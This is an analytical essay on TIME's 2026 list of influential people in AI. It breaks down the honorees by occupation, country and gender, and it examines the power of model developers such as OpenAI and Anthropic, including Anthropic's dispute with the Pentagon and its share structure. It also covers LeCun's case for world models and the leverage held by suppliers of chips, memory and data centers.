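| Occupation | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers and Thinkers (22 of 49) | Total |
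|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 20 | 18 | 6 | 44 |
| Other company staff | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Artist or media figure | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Other nonprofit | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Academic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Official | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Campaigner | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Investor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 22 | 73 |

Of the 73 confirmed honorees, 52 work for companies. They would be a majority of the full 100 even if none of the 27 unconfirmed honorees worked for one.

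Some people could reasonably go in another row. Affleck counts as an artist because TIME lists him as "Actor and filmmaker", while Gordon-Levitt, also an actor, counts as a campaigner because TIME lists his role in the Creators Coalition. In covering the list, 杨 calls Fei-Fei Li a Stanford professor, while 凤凰网 calls her the head of World Labs. Tegmark is a physics professor at MIT, but he counts as a campaigner because he takes part in the AI debate mainly through the Future of Life Institute. Steinberger goes in the nonprofit row because OpenClaw is a free software project and no other row fits better.

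Two commentators draw nearly opposite conclusions about which industries are gaining. Вильтовский notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree are missing, and infers that the emphasis has moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications. The State of AI finds the Leaders "stacked with people who own physical objects" and lists nine people from chip, cloud and data center companies, including Ellison, Tan, Intrator and Payne.

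The roster fits the second reading better. Nine of the 51 Leaders and Innovators sell computing power or the chips it depends on, which is a lot for one part of the industry. Вильтовский's evidence is also weak, because Huang is the only one of the four absent men who mainly supplies computing power. But "stacked" is a bit strong, because two of the nine, Mehrotra and Feldman, are Innovators, which leaves seven suppliers among the 26 Leaders.

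### Where the categories mislead

The State of AI's mistake is easy to understand, because neither occupation nor company size separates Leaders from Innovators. Mehrotra, who runs Micron, one of three companies that dominate the market for memory chips, is an Innovator, while the founders of a Senegalese health startup and a Ukrainian drone maker are Leaders.

Public officials are just as scattered across the categories. Raman, who runs the US government body that tests AI models, is the only Leader who doesn't work for a company. Bogdan-Martin also runs a public agency but is a Shaper. Barnes, whose nonprofit also tests models, isn't a Leader either.

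The Thinkers include at least two people with practical jobs. Sutskever helps run a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Parker works on Nvidia's environmental footprint. According to Tom's Hardware, his profile covers data centers' energy and water use and Nvidia's switch to liquid cooling for its latest chips.

The people who decide what AI models get built appear in every category. Altman is a Leader, Yang an Innovator, Clark a Shaper and Sutskever a Thinker.

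### Countries

| Country | Leaders | Innovators | Shapers and Thinkers (22 of 49) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 15 | 19 | 51 |
| China | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Eight countries with one honoree each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 22 | 73 |

The eight countries are Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Senegal, Singapore, Switzerland and Ukraine.

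Counting by headquarters places some honorees in unexpected countries. LeCun counts toward France because his company is based in Paris, although he has taught at New York University for many years. Stella Li counts toward China, although she has long run BYD's business abroad. Reclassifying the doubtful cases would change the American total by about four at most.

The Chinese total depends more on the definition. 杨 names ten honorees from China, one more than the table, because the ten include Xiao Hong, whose company moved to Singapore. 凤凰网 counts 11 because it includes people of Chinese descent, which adds Fei-Fei Li, who works in California. Both totals are correct by their own definitions, but only 杨's is close to a count by country.

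### Is the list unbalanced?

Critics often complain that lists like this one have too many North Americans, too many men and too few academics. The confirmed names allow a partial test of this complaint. The lowest possible total for each group includes none of the 27 unconfirmed honorees, and the highest includes all of them. Gender is based on the pronouns that honorees or their employers use in public.

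| Group | Among the 51 Leaders and Innovators | Among all 73 confirmed | Possible total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Americans | 33 | 52 | 52 to 79 |
| Men | 40 | 54 | 54 to 81 |
| Academics | 1 | 3 | 3 to 30 |

North Americans and men each make up a majority of the list, regardless of who the 27 unconfirmed honorees are. The North American share of the full list is probably closer to the 65% among Leaders and Innovators than to the 71% among all confirmed names, because news reports tend to name famous Americans such as Hilton and Sanders.

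The United States and Canada have under 5% of the world's people, so they are heavily overrepresented relative to population. But a list of influential people should reflect influence. American companies make most of the leading models and design most of the chips that run them, so an accurate list would probably have an American majority too.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns specific omissions. 凤凰网 notes that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, were both on the 2025 list but not this one. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Wei very likely has at least as much influence over AI as some of the American writers and filmmakers who made the list.

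Women are 19 of the 73 confirmed honorees (26%). They are six of the 44 company heads (14%) and 13 of the other 29 honorees (45%). Most of the imbalance comes from the company heads, and much of that probably reflects who runs technology companies rather than the preferences of TIME's editors.

The editors also seem to have looked below the top job at some companies. Five Leaders work for a company without heading it, and four of them are women: Ibrahim, He, Pineau and Reid. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, isn't on the list, but Reid, his head of search, is. The editors may have wanted more women, fresh names, or the executive closest to the year's story. He Tingbo's place is easy to defend on influence alone, because she runs Huawei's semiconductor business and may well matter more to Chinese AI chips than the company's founder does.

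Including Lisa Su would have improved the list's gender balance and better reflected influence in AI. She runs AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, and Tom's Hardware was right to find her absence strange. The 2023 list had 41 women and nonbinary people, according to the Philippine newspaper Tribune. To match that with women alone, 22 of the 27 unconfirmed names on the 2026 list would have to be women.

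The count is least informative about academics, because more of them could easily be among the unconfirmed Thinkers, where one would expect to find them. Of the 51 Leaders and Innovators, only Anandkumar is listed under a university post. *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list* (Kumar, 2026) presents her as a professor honored alongside "AI power players" from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

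Counting by job title also misses some academics. Li, LeCun, Tegmark, Pineau, Saria and Mirhoseini hold or have recently held professorships, and adding them would raise the confirmed total from three to nine. Five of those six now also have a company post. Training a frontier model costs far more than a university can usually afford, so a professor who wants to build one has a strong reason to start or join a company, and then appears on a list like this as an executive.

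## Honorees who decide what AI models are built

At a frontier developer, a few executives decide which models to train, when to release them and which uses to refuse. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so starting one usually means postponing another. Releases are hard to undo because customers build products on a model and rivals study it. A company can refuse a use by training the model to decline such requests or by forbidding the use in its contracts.

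Six of the Leaders decide what AI models are built at three American companies: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Mark Chen at OpenAI, Elon Musk at SpaceX, and Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

Altman makes the final decisions at OpenAI as chief executive, and Chen runs research. Brockman now runs large parts of the company, including revenue and product marketing, according to The State of AI. Outsiders rarely learn which of the three made a particular decision, so it makes sense that TIME gave them one entry. They also choose who works on safety, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

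OpenAI's most consequential public decision of 2026 may have been its agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks. Altman announced it on February 27, the day a Pentagon deadline for Anthropic expired. He said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The Pentagon could then drop Anthropic's model, Claude, and still have a frontier model. But Google and Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts, so the military would probably have found another supplier within months if Altman had declined. If so, the main effect of his decision was to let the Pentagon replace Claude more quickly and easily.

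Musk controls both a model developer and the data centers it uses, since he merged xAI into SpaceX. His position is also more secure than Altman's, because SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before its stock market listing in June. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, though only for a few days.

One of Musk's decisions helped a competitor. Anthropic has reportedly committed to paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute through 2029, according to The State of AI. SpaceX could have used that compute to train its own models. Another owner with spare chips might well have signed the same contract, since the price is very good. Musk could probably have refused on his own, though, while another owner would have had to persuade a board or other shareholders to turn the money down.

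### Anthropic's refusal

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president and chairs its board. Their clearest decision of 2026 was to keep two limits on what the US military could do with Claude.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, gives this sequence:

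- In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- On February 24, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept it.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

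President Trump also ordered federal agencies to sever ties with the company, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that one designation rests on a defense procurement statute and the other on a statute that covers government purchasing more broadly. This is why one court could find the Pentagon's conduct unlawful while another upheld it.

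| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | March 26: for Anthropic (preliminary injunction) | April 8: against Anthropic (no pause) |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| Next step | Probable government appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

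The Washington judges did expect Anthropic to "suffer some irreparable harm" while it waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and they scheduled arguments for May. MeriTalk reported that in the meantime Anthropic could work for other agencies but not the Pentagon. Defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

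Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco saw the designation as punishment for speech. She wrote that neither the Constitution nor the statute let officials "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Her ruling, which came at about the same time as TIME's list, had little practical effect on the Pentagon. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, said on September 3 that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

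The Washington court then upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic’s case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

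#### What the refusal changed

How much the refusal mattered depends heavily on the outcome in question. It greatly affected whether the Pentagon uses Claude. In February Hegseth wanted broader access to the model, and in March his department ordered its removal.

Anthropic's stand probably had much less effect on whether the military uses AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons, because other developers sell similar models. If OpenAI's contract does contain comparable limits, Anthropic may have made it easier for Altman to ask for them. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could just as easily deter the next company from asking.

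The refusal also changed the law in a way Anthropic didn't want. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. The Amodeis failed to make the Pentagon accept their terms, so by Dahl's definition they had little power over it. They still changed several outcomes, which is enough for influence in the broader sense.

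A chief executive hired mainly to raise revenue would probably have signed the contract. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so by then the whole contract was worth little more than a day's sales. But losing government agencies and defense contractors as customers was a much bigger threat. Anthropic's board might not have hired such an executive, though, and many of the company's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leadership matters, and somewhat weaker evidence that Dario Amodei personally does.

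### Who controls Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document US companies file before such a sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
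| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic warns public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The company still raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history, and its shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

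The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. That is roughly 1.4% of the company each, or about 10% together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

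Dario and Daniela Amodei can't use that vote alone. Assuming each founder counts equally, they need two of the other five to reach a majority of four. Lichtenberg explains that without a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes. For example, suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it, and one abstains. If public shareholders vote 60 to 40 in favor, the Class F votes split the same way and the merger passes.

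The siblings' position could get stronger as other founders leave. The Class F share disappears only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days. If only the siblings and one other founder were left, the siblings would be a majority.

Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann isn't one of the seven, even though Anthropic still describes him as a co-founder.

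#### The trust and the board

The board has the formal power to replace a chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could hold it to its public mission. The trust has five seats and four current members: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. That seems fair, because none of the four is known mainly for work on AI.

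The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board shortly before the filing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of those four was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and three others, including the Amodeis. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided a vote that split along those lines.

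Employees may decide the outcome of a serious dispute. Anthropic planned their special shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 depended on employees threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have some of that power formally, so losing their support would endanger a chief executive much more than losing that of the public shareholders.

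### Founders or office?

Dario Amodei's everyday influence comes mostly from his job. As chief executive he can approve a training run, delay a release or change a contract's terms, and a successor could do the same. But the seven founders as a group hold the power to outvote every other shareholder, and a successor wouldn't inherit his place in the founders' company.

Anthropic issued the Class F share only when it went public in November, so the new structure can't explain the Amodeis' refusal of the Pentagon in February. At that time, they depended on their positions in the company and on the support of the board and staff. The new structure does make it harder for investors to punish a similar decision in future.

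Founder control also doesn't free the founders from competition. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having its AI systems help build better ones, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also finds that Anthropic won't slow its development of frontier models unless the whole industry does. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company also has $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, which it has to pay for whether or not it wants to train larger models.

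The founders probably have a lot of influence over what Claude refuses to do and whom Anthropic sells it to, but less over how quickly the whole field moves. If Anthropic stopped training frontier models, its customers and researchers would move to OpenAI, Google and others, and the field might be delayed by a few months. That delay could be valuable if the time went to safety work, but it is a much smaller effect than you would expect from the founders' formal powers.

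### Yann LeCun's case against scaling language models

Four other honorees are known for backing their own technical directions. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, most directly challenges what OpenAI and Anthropic are doing. He thinks larger language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun says that Mark Zuckerberg tried to dissuade him from leaving Meta in November 2025 by suggesting that he would struggle to find funding and convince the market. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, had raised $1.03 billion in seed funding by March 2026, according to The State of AI.

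LeCun has made several arguments over the years. One is about errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If every token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about one in 23,000.

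LeCun also makes an argument about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes of visual data a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large language model trains on a similar amount of text, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child understands things about gravity, balance and solid objects that people rarely write down.

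His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that such a system should predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail. To plan a drive past some trees, a car needs to predict where the road goes but not how each leaf will move. In simplified form:

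1. An encoder turns what the system observes into a summary, s.
2. A predictor estimates the next summary if the system takes action a.
3. The system tries out many possible sequences of actions inside the model.
4. It carries out the sequence whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

A language model could in principle do something similar in words, but LeCun thinks words leave out too much of the physical world for this to work well.

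#### What recent results say

The argument about errors now looks wrong, at least in its simple form. Language models in late 2026 write long mathematical proofs that pass a computer's line-by-line check, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They would almost never succeed at this if each token carried even a small, irreversible risk of failure. The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but models can notice a mistake, test their work and go back.

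LeCun could reasonably reply that these systems succeed partly because their developers went beyond scaling language models. Besides training bigger models on more text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed, and they give models tools for checking answers. Mathematics and programming suit this approach unusually well, because the whole problem can be put into symbols and a computer can often check the result. But this reply makes LeCun's claim much less interesting, since OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems by extending language models rather than abandoning them.

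Robotics is a better test of his view. In June 2025 his former colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*, a world model of the kind he favors. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on only about 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is decent evidence that video can teach a machine useful things about objects. It doesn't show that language models can't learn the same things, and many robotics groups now build on models trained on both text and images. Even if LeCun is right that world models will matter a lot for robots, he could be wrong that language models are a dead end.

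### Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Fei-Fei Li

Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, helped lead the push to scale language models and now doubts that scaling is enough. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, and that today's models generalize much worse than people do. His company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build a safe superintelligence without selling other products first. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. The company publishes almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders can't say what its technical direction is.

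Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab. Its first product, Tinker, lets researchers adapt open-weight models without managing the computers used for training. The product reflects a disagreement more about who should get to shape models than about how intelligence works. Murati raised about $2 billion in 2025, but two of her co-founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

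Li uses the term "world model" differently from LeCun. Her company, World Labs, sells Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore. LeCun wants a model that predicts the consequences of actions and mostly ignores appearance, but appearance matters a lot to a designer using Marble.

### Does funding count as influence?

The money LeCun has raised for world models already influences what researchers study. He can hire people who would otherwise have worked on language models, and his fundraising may make it easier for others to raise money for the same idea. If he had stayed at Meta, somebody else would probably have worked on world models, but perhaps with a smaller budget or a few years later.

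It isn't yet influence over what AI systems can do. One can estimate that influence by multiplying the chance that the idea works by the difference its backer makes if it does. If world models have a 20% chance of becoming the main route to advanced AI, and LeCun's company has a 10% chance of being the reason if they do, his expected influence on that outcome is two percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but two points of influence on a question this large would matter more than near-certain control of a minor product.

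The sums are also small compared with what the frontier developers spend. LeCun's $1.03 billion would cover less than a month of Anthropic's reported payments to SpaceX. If he needs computing on that scale to show that his approach works, he'll have to raise money several more times. He is betting partly that he'll need much less, which would make the comparison less important.

LeCun, Li and Sutskever have all won a bet like this before. LeCun was training convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images, in 1989. Li's team published ImageNet, a very large collection of labeled pictures, in 2009. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues trained a convolutional network on ImageNet and beat every rival system by a wide margin, after which much of the field switched to neural networks. That success is a good reason to take their current ideas seriously. But LeCun's bet took 23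 years to succeed, and a magazine judging his influence over AI in 1995 would have had little to go on except his reputation.

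## Honorees who supply the chips, data centers and money

Training a larger model requires processors, memory, a building with enough electricity, and money. Eleven honorees sell or fund these things. If these honorees can withhold those resources, they have some control over what Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can build, however firmly those two control their own companies.

### Why scarcity gives a supplier power

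AI hardware works only in combination. A processor is useless without memory, and both need electricity, so the scarcest input sets the total:

working chips = min(chips delivered, chips the memory can serve, chips the electricity can run)

Suppose a developer has 100,000 processors, enough memory for 90,000 and enough electricity for 60,000. It can run only 60,000. Buying more processors won't help, and anyone who can supply electricity for another 10,000 can charge a lot for it. Once the developer has electricity for 90,000, the memory maker has the stronger bargaining position.

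A supplier's power over a developer depends on more than scarcity. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. The more B wants what A has, and the harder it is to get elsewhere, the more B depends on A. The supplier may also depend on the developer, so we also need to know how easily the supplier could replace it.

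Even a supplier that refuses no one can set a developer back considerably by serving a rival first, because the supply of computing power is growing so fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, a shipment that would have been 10% of the world's new capacity this quarter would be only about 6% if it arrived six months late.

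### Chip design

Nvidia designs most of the processors that AI developers use, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is not on the list. The American chip designers on the list mostly help developers rely less on Nvidia, as Huawei and SMIC do in China.

Hock Tan's company, Broadcom, helps large customers develop their own processors. The customer decides what the chip should compute. Broadcom's engineers turn that into a layout a factory can produce and add the circuits that move data between chips. Google has developed its AI processors with Broadcom for about a decade, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced plans to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom by the end of 2029.

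Few companies have engineers who can do this work. A new chip usually takes two years or more, so a customer who changes partner halfway through loses much of that time. Tan can delay a customer by declining its project or putting his best engineers on a competitor's. But a handful of customers buy nearly all of Broadcom's custom AI chips, so losing one would probably hurt the company. Google has reportedly brought in the Taiwanese company MediaTek to work on some of its processors.

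Andrew Feldman's company, Cerebras, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate from a whole wafer of silicon. The chip's built-in memory makes it very fast at running models and reduces the need for separate memory chips. OpenAI could run its models without Cerebras, but more slowly. In January 2026 it agreed to take up to 750 megawatts of computing from the company through 2028.

Andrew Feldman's chip company, Cerebras, has had trouble from depending on one customer. When it first filed to go public in 2024, it disclosed that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 was also an investor, and a US government review of its stake delayed the share sale. Cerebras later withdrew the filing.

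Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie of Ricursive Intelligence want to shorten the time it takes to design a chip. At Google they led work on software that learns where to place a chip's components, which they published in *Nature* in 2021. Google has used the method on several generations of its own AI chips, although some chip design researchers dispute that it beats existing tools. If Ricursive could cut the design of a chip from two years to a few months, more developers could afford to have their own and would depend less on Tan's engineers, though they would still have to wait for a factory to make the chip.

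### Memory

A model's parameters have to be in memory close to the processor. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so holding it takes at least four processors with 288 gigabytes of memory each. AI processors mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Micron, led by Sanjay Mehrotra, makes it, as do its two main rivals, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung.

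Micron has said that the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making it reduces the supply for phones and computers. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%.

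Mehrotra told analysts in December 2025 that Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers. The same month, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to supply larger customers.

Mehrotra's choices may affect phone buyers more than AI developers, who can usually outbid them. These choices also seem to depend little on him personally, because AI customers pay more and any successor would want to sell to them. He has more discretion over which AI customer to supply first and how many factories to start now for a market several years away. Caution is understandable, because prices will collapse if the three producers build too much, as happened after previous memory booms. But if all three build too little, the shortage will limit AI developers for years.

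### Data centers and cloud services

Four honorees run companies that own or operate data centers and rent out the computers inside them. According to The State of AI, Jacobs's letter introducing the list directs readers to TIME's reporting on data centers in Norway, Tennessee and Texas. The editors evidently saw data center construction as one of the year's main stories.

These suppliers have trouble getting finished buildings with working power. Michael Intrator's CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract at the end of September 2026 but only about 1.7 gigawatts running, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). During the quarter, it signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts and switched on about 200. An earlier delay occurred because an outside company was late in putting up buildings, even though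 electricity was available, according to a summary of CoreWeave's 2025 results on the investor site Alpha Spread. A landlord, builder, construction union or power company can therefore delay CoreWeave and, in turn, its customers.

Larry Ellison's Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing, with more than 300,000 processors, in the quarter that ended in August, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's earnings call. That was nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle has handed over six of the eight buildings. If Abilene had been a year late, OpenAI would probably have had to train Astra elsewhere, train it later or make it smaller.

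Oracle's agreement with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Scott (2026) in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*. CoreWeave's figures below come from its November 2025 results on Business Wire, and the company may have signed more contracts with both customers since.

| Supplier | Customer | Value | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | OpenAI | $300 billion | Five years |
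| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | OpenAI | $38 billion, extended by $100 billion in February 2026 | Seven years, then eight for the extension |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | About $1.25 billion a month | Through 2029 |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI | Up to $22.4 billion | Several years |
| CoreWeave | Meta | Up to $14.2 billion | Several years |

Matt Garman of AWS is in the most comfortable position of the four. Amazon pays for its data centers largely out of the cash its business generates, so losing any one AI customer would not ruin it. AWS also designs its own AI processor, Trainium, which Anthropic has used to train models and which makes AWS somewhat less dependent on Nvidia.

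In January 2021, before Garman ran the company, AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer that few other companies wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic each buy from several cloud companies, partly so that no single one can take them offline. If Garman cut either of them off, he would slow it down, but AWS would lose an enormous contract to a competitor.

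Josh Payne's British company, Nscale, is much smaller. In October 2025 it announced that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia processors at sites in Europe and the United States. Microsoft has many other suppliers and builds its own data centers, so Payne is almost certainly the more dependent partner. He may have more influence over the British government, which wants AI computing inside the country and has few local companies to buy it from.

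### How much CoreWeave depends on its customers

At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog, the contracts it had signed but not yet turned into revenue. By the autumn no customer was above 35%, according to Alpha Spread. The November 2025 results suggest a slightly higher share for OpenAI, whose commitments of up to $22.4 billion were 40% of the $55.6 billion backlog. That percentage may be too high, because $22.4 billion was an upper limit and CoreWeave had probably delivered some of it already.

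The backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. That should make CoreWeave less dependent on any one customer. But it has borrowed so heavily that losing even a fairly small share of its revenue would hurt it.

Suppose that a customer who provides 20% of CoreWeave's revenue had stopped paying in the third quarter of 2026. The processors, buildings and loans would cost nearly the same whether anyone used them or not. Ignoring the savings on electricity, the quarter would have looked like this:

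| | Actual | Without the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $2.93 billion |
| Operating income | $0.21 billion | −$0.53 billion |
| Interest | $0.85 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Operating income minus interest | −$0.64 billion | −$1.37 billion |

The supplier's shortfall would have more than doubled. A customer that can cause that has, at least in theory, a lot of power over the supplier.

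The threat is serious only if CoreWeave can't rent the same machines to somebody else, and in 2026 it could. Intrator told analysts in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026). CoreWeave's managers said they raised prices about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and some older processors were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. With other customers waiting, CoreWeave might even have profited from losing one on an old, cheap contract.

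If demand for AI cooled, CoreWeave would lose this protection when it most needed it. Its customers would all want less computing at about the same time, so it couldn't replace any that left. Newer processors would also make its old ones worth less, while its debt stayed the same. Suppliers do seem to hold power over developers in 2026, but that power depends on the shortage lasting.

CoreWeave's customers are also helping to finance it. In the third quarter they paid about $2.1 billion in advance for computing, more than CoreWeave's entire operating cash flow. Intrator expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Global Data Center Hub argues that this is probably the cheapest money CoreWeave can get, since its debt costs 7.9% a year on average.

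Once a customer has prepaid CoreWeave, it has less power to demand better terms and a strong interest in keeping the company out of bankruptcy, because it could lose both its money and its place in the queue. Developers accept this arrangement, which is decent evidence that they find computing very hard to get elsewhere.

### Oracle and OpenAI

Oracle is bigger and older than CoreWeave, but it has made a bigger bet on one customer. Its contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, equal to two-thirds of the $90 billion minimum Oracle expects in total revenue for its current financial year.

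Oracle has to build most of the capacity before OpenAI pays for it. It plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion this year. On November 20, after raising $20 billion that month, it announced that it had all the funding it needed for the contract and that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Dina (2026) points out in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle was denying media reports before they appeared. The money came from stock and bond sales and from financing by Oracle's suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

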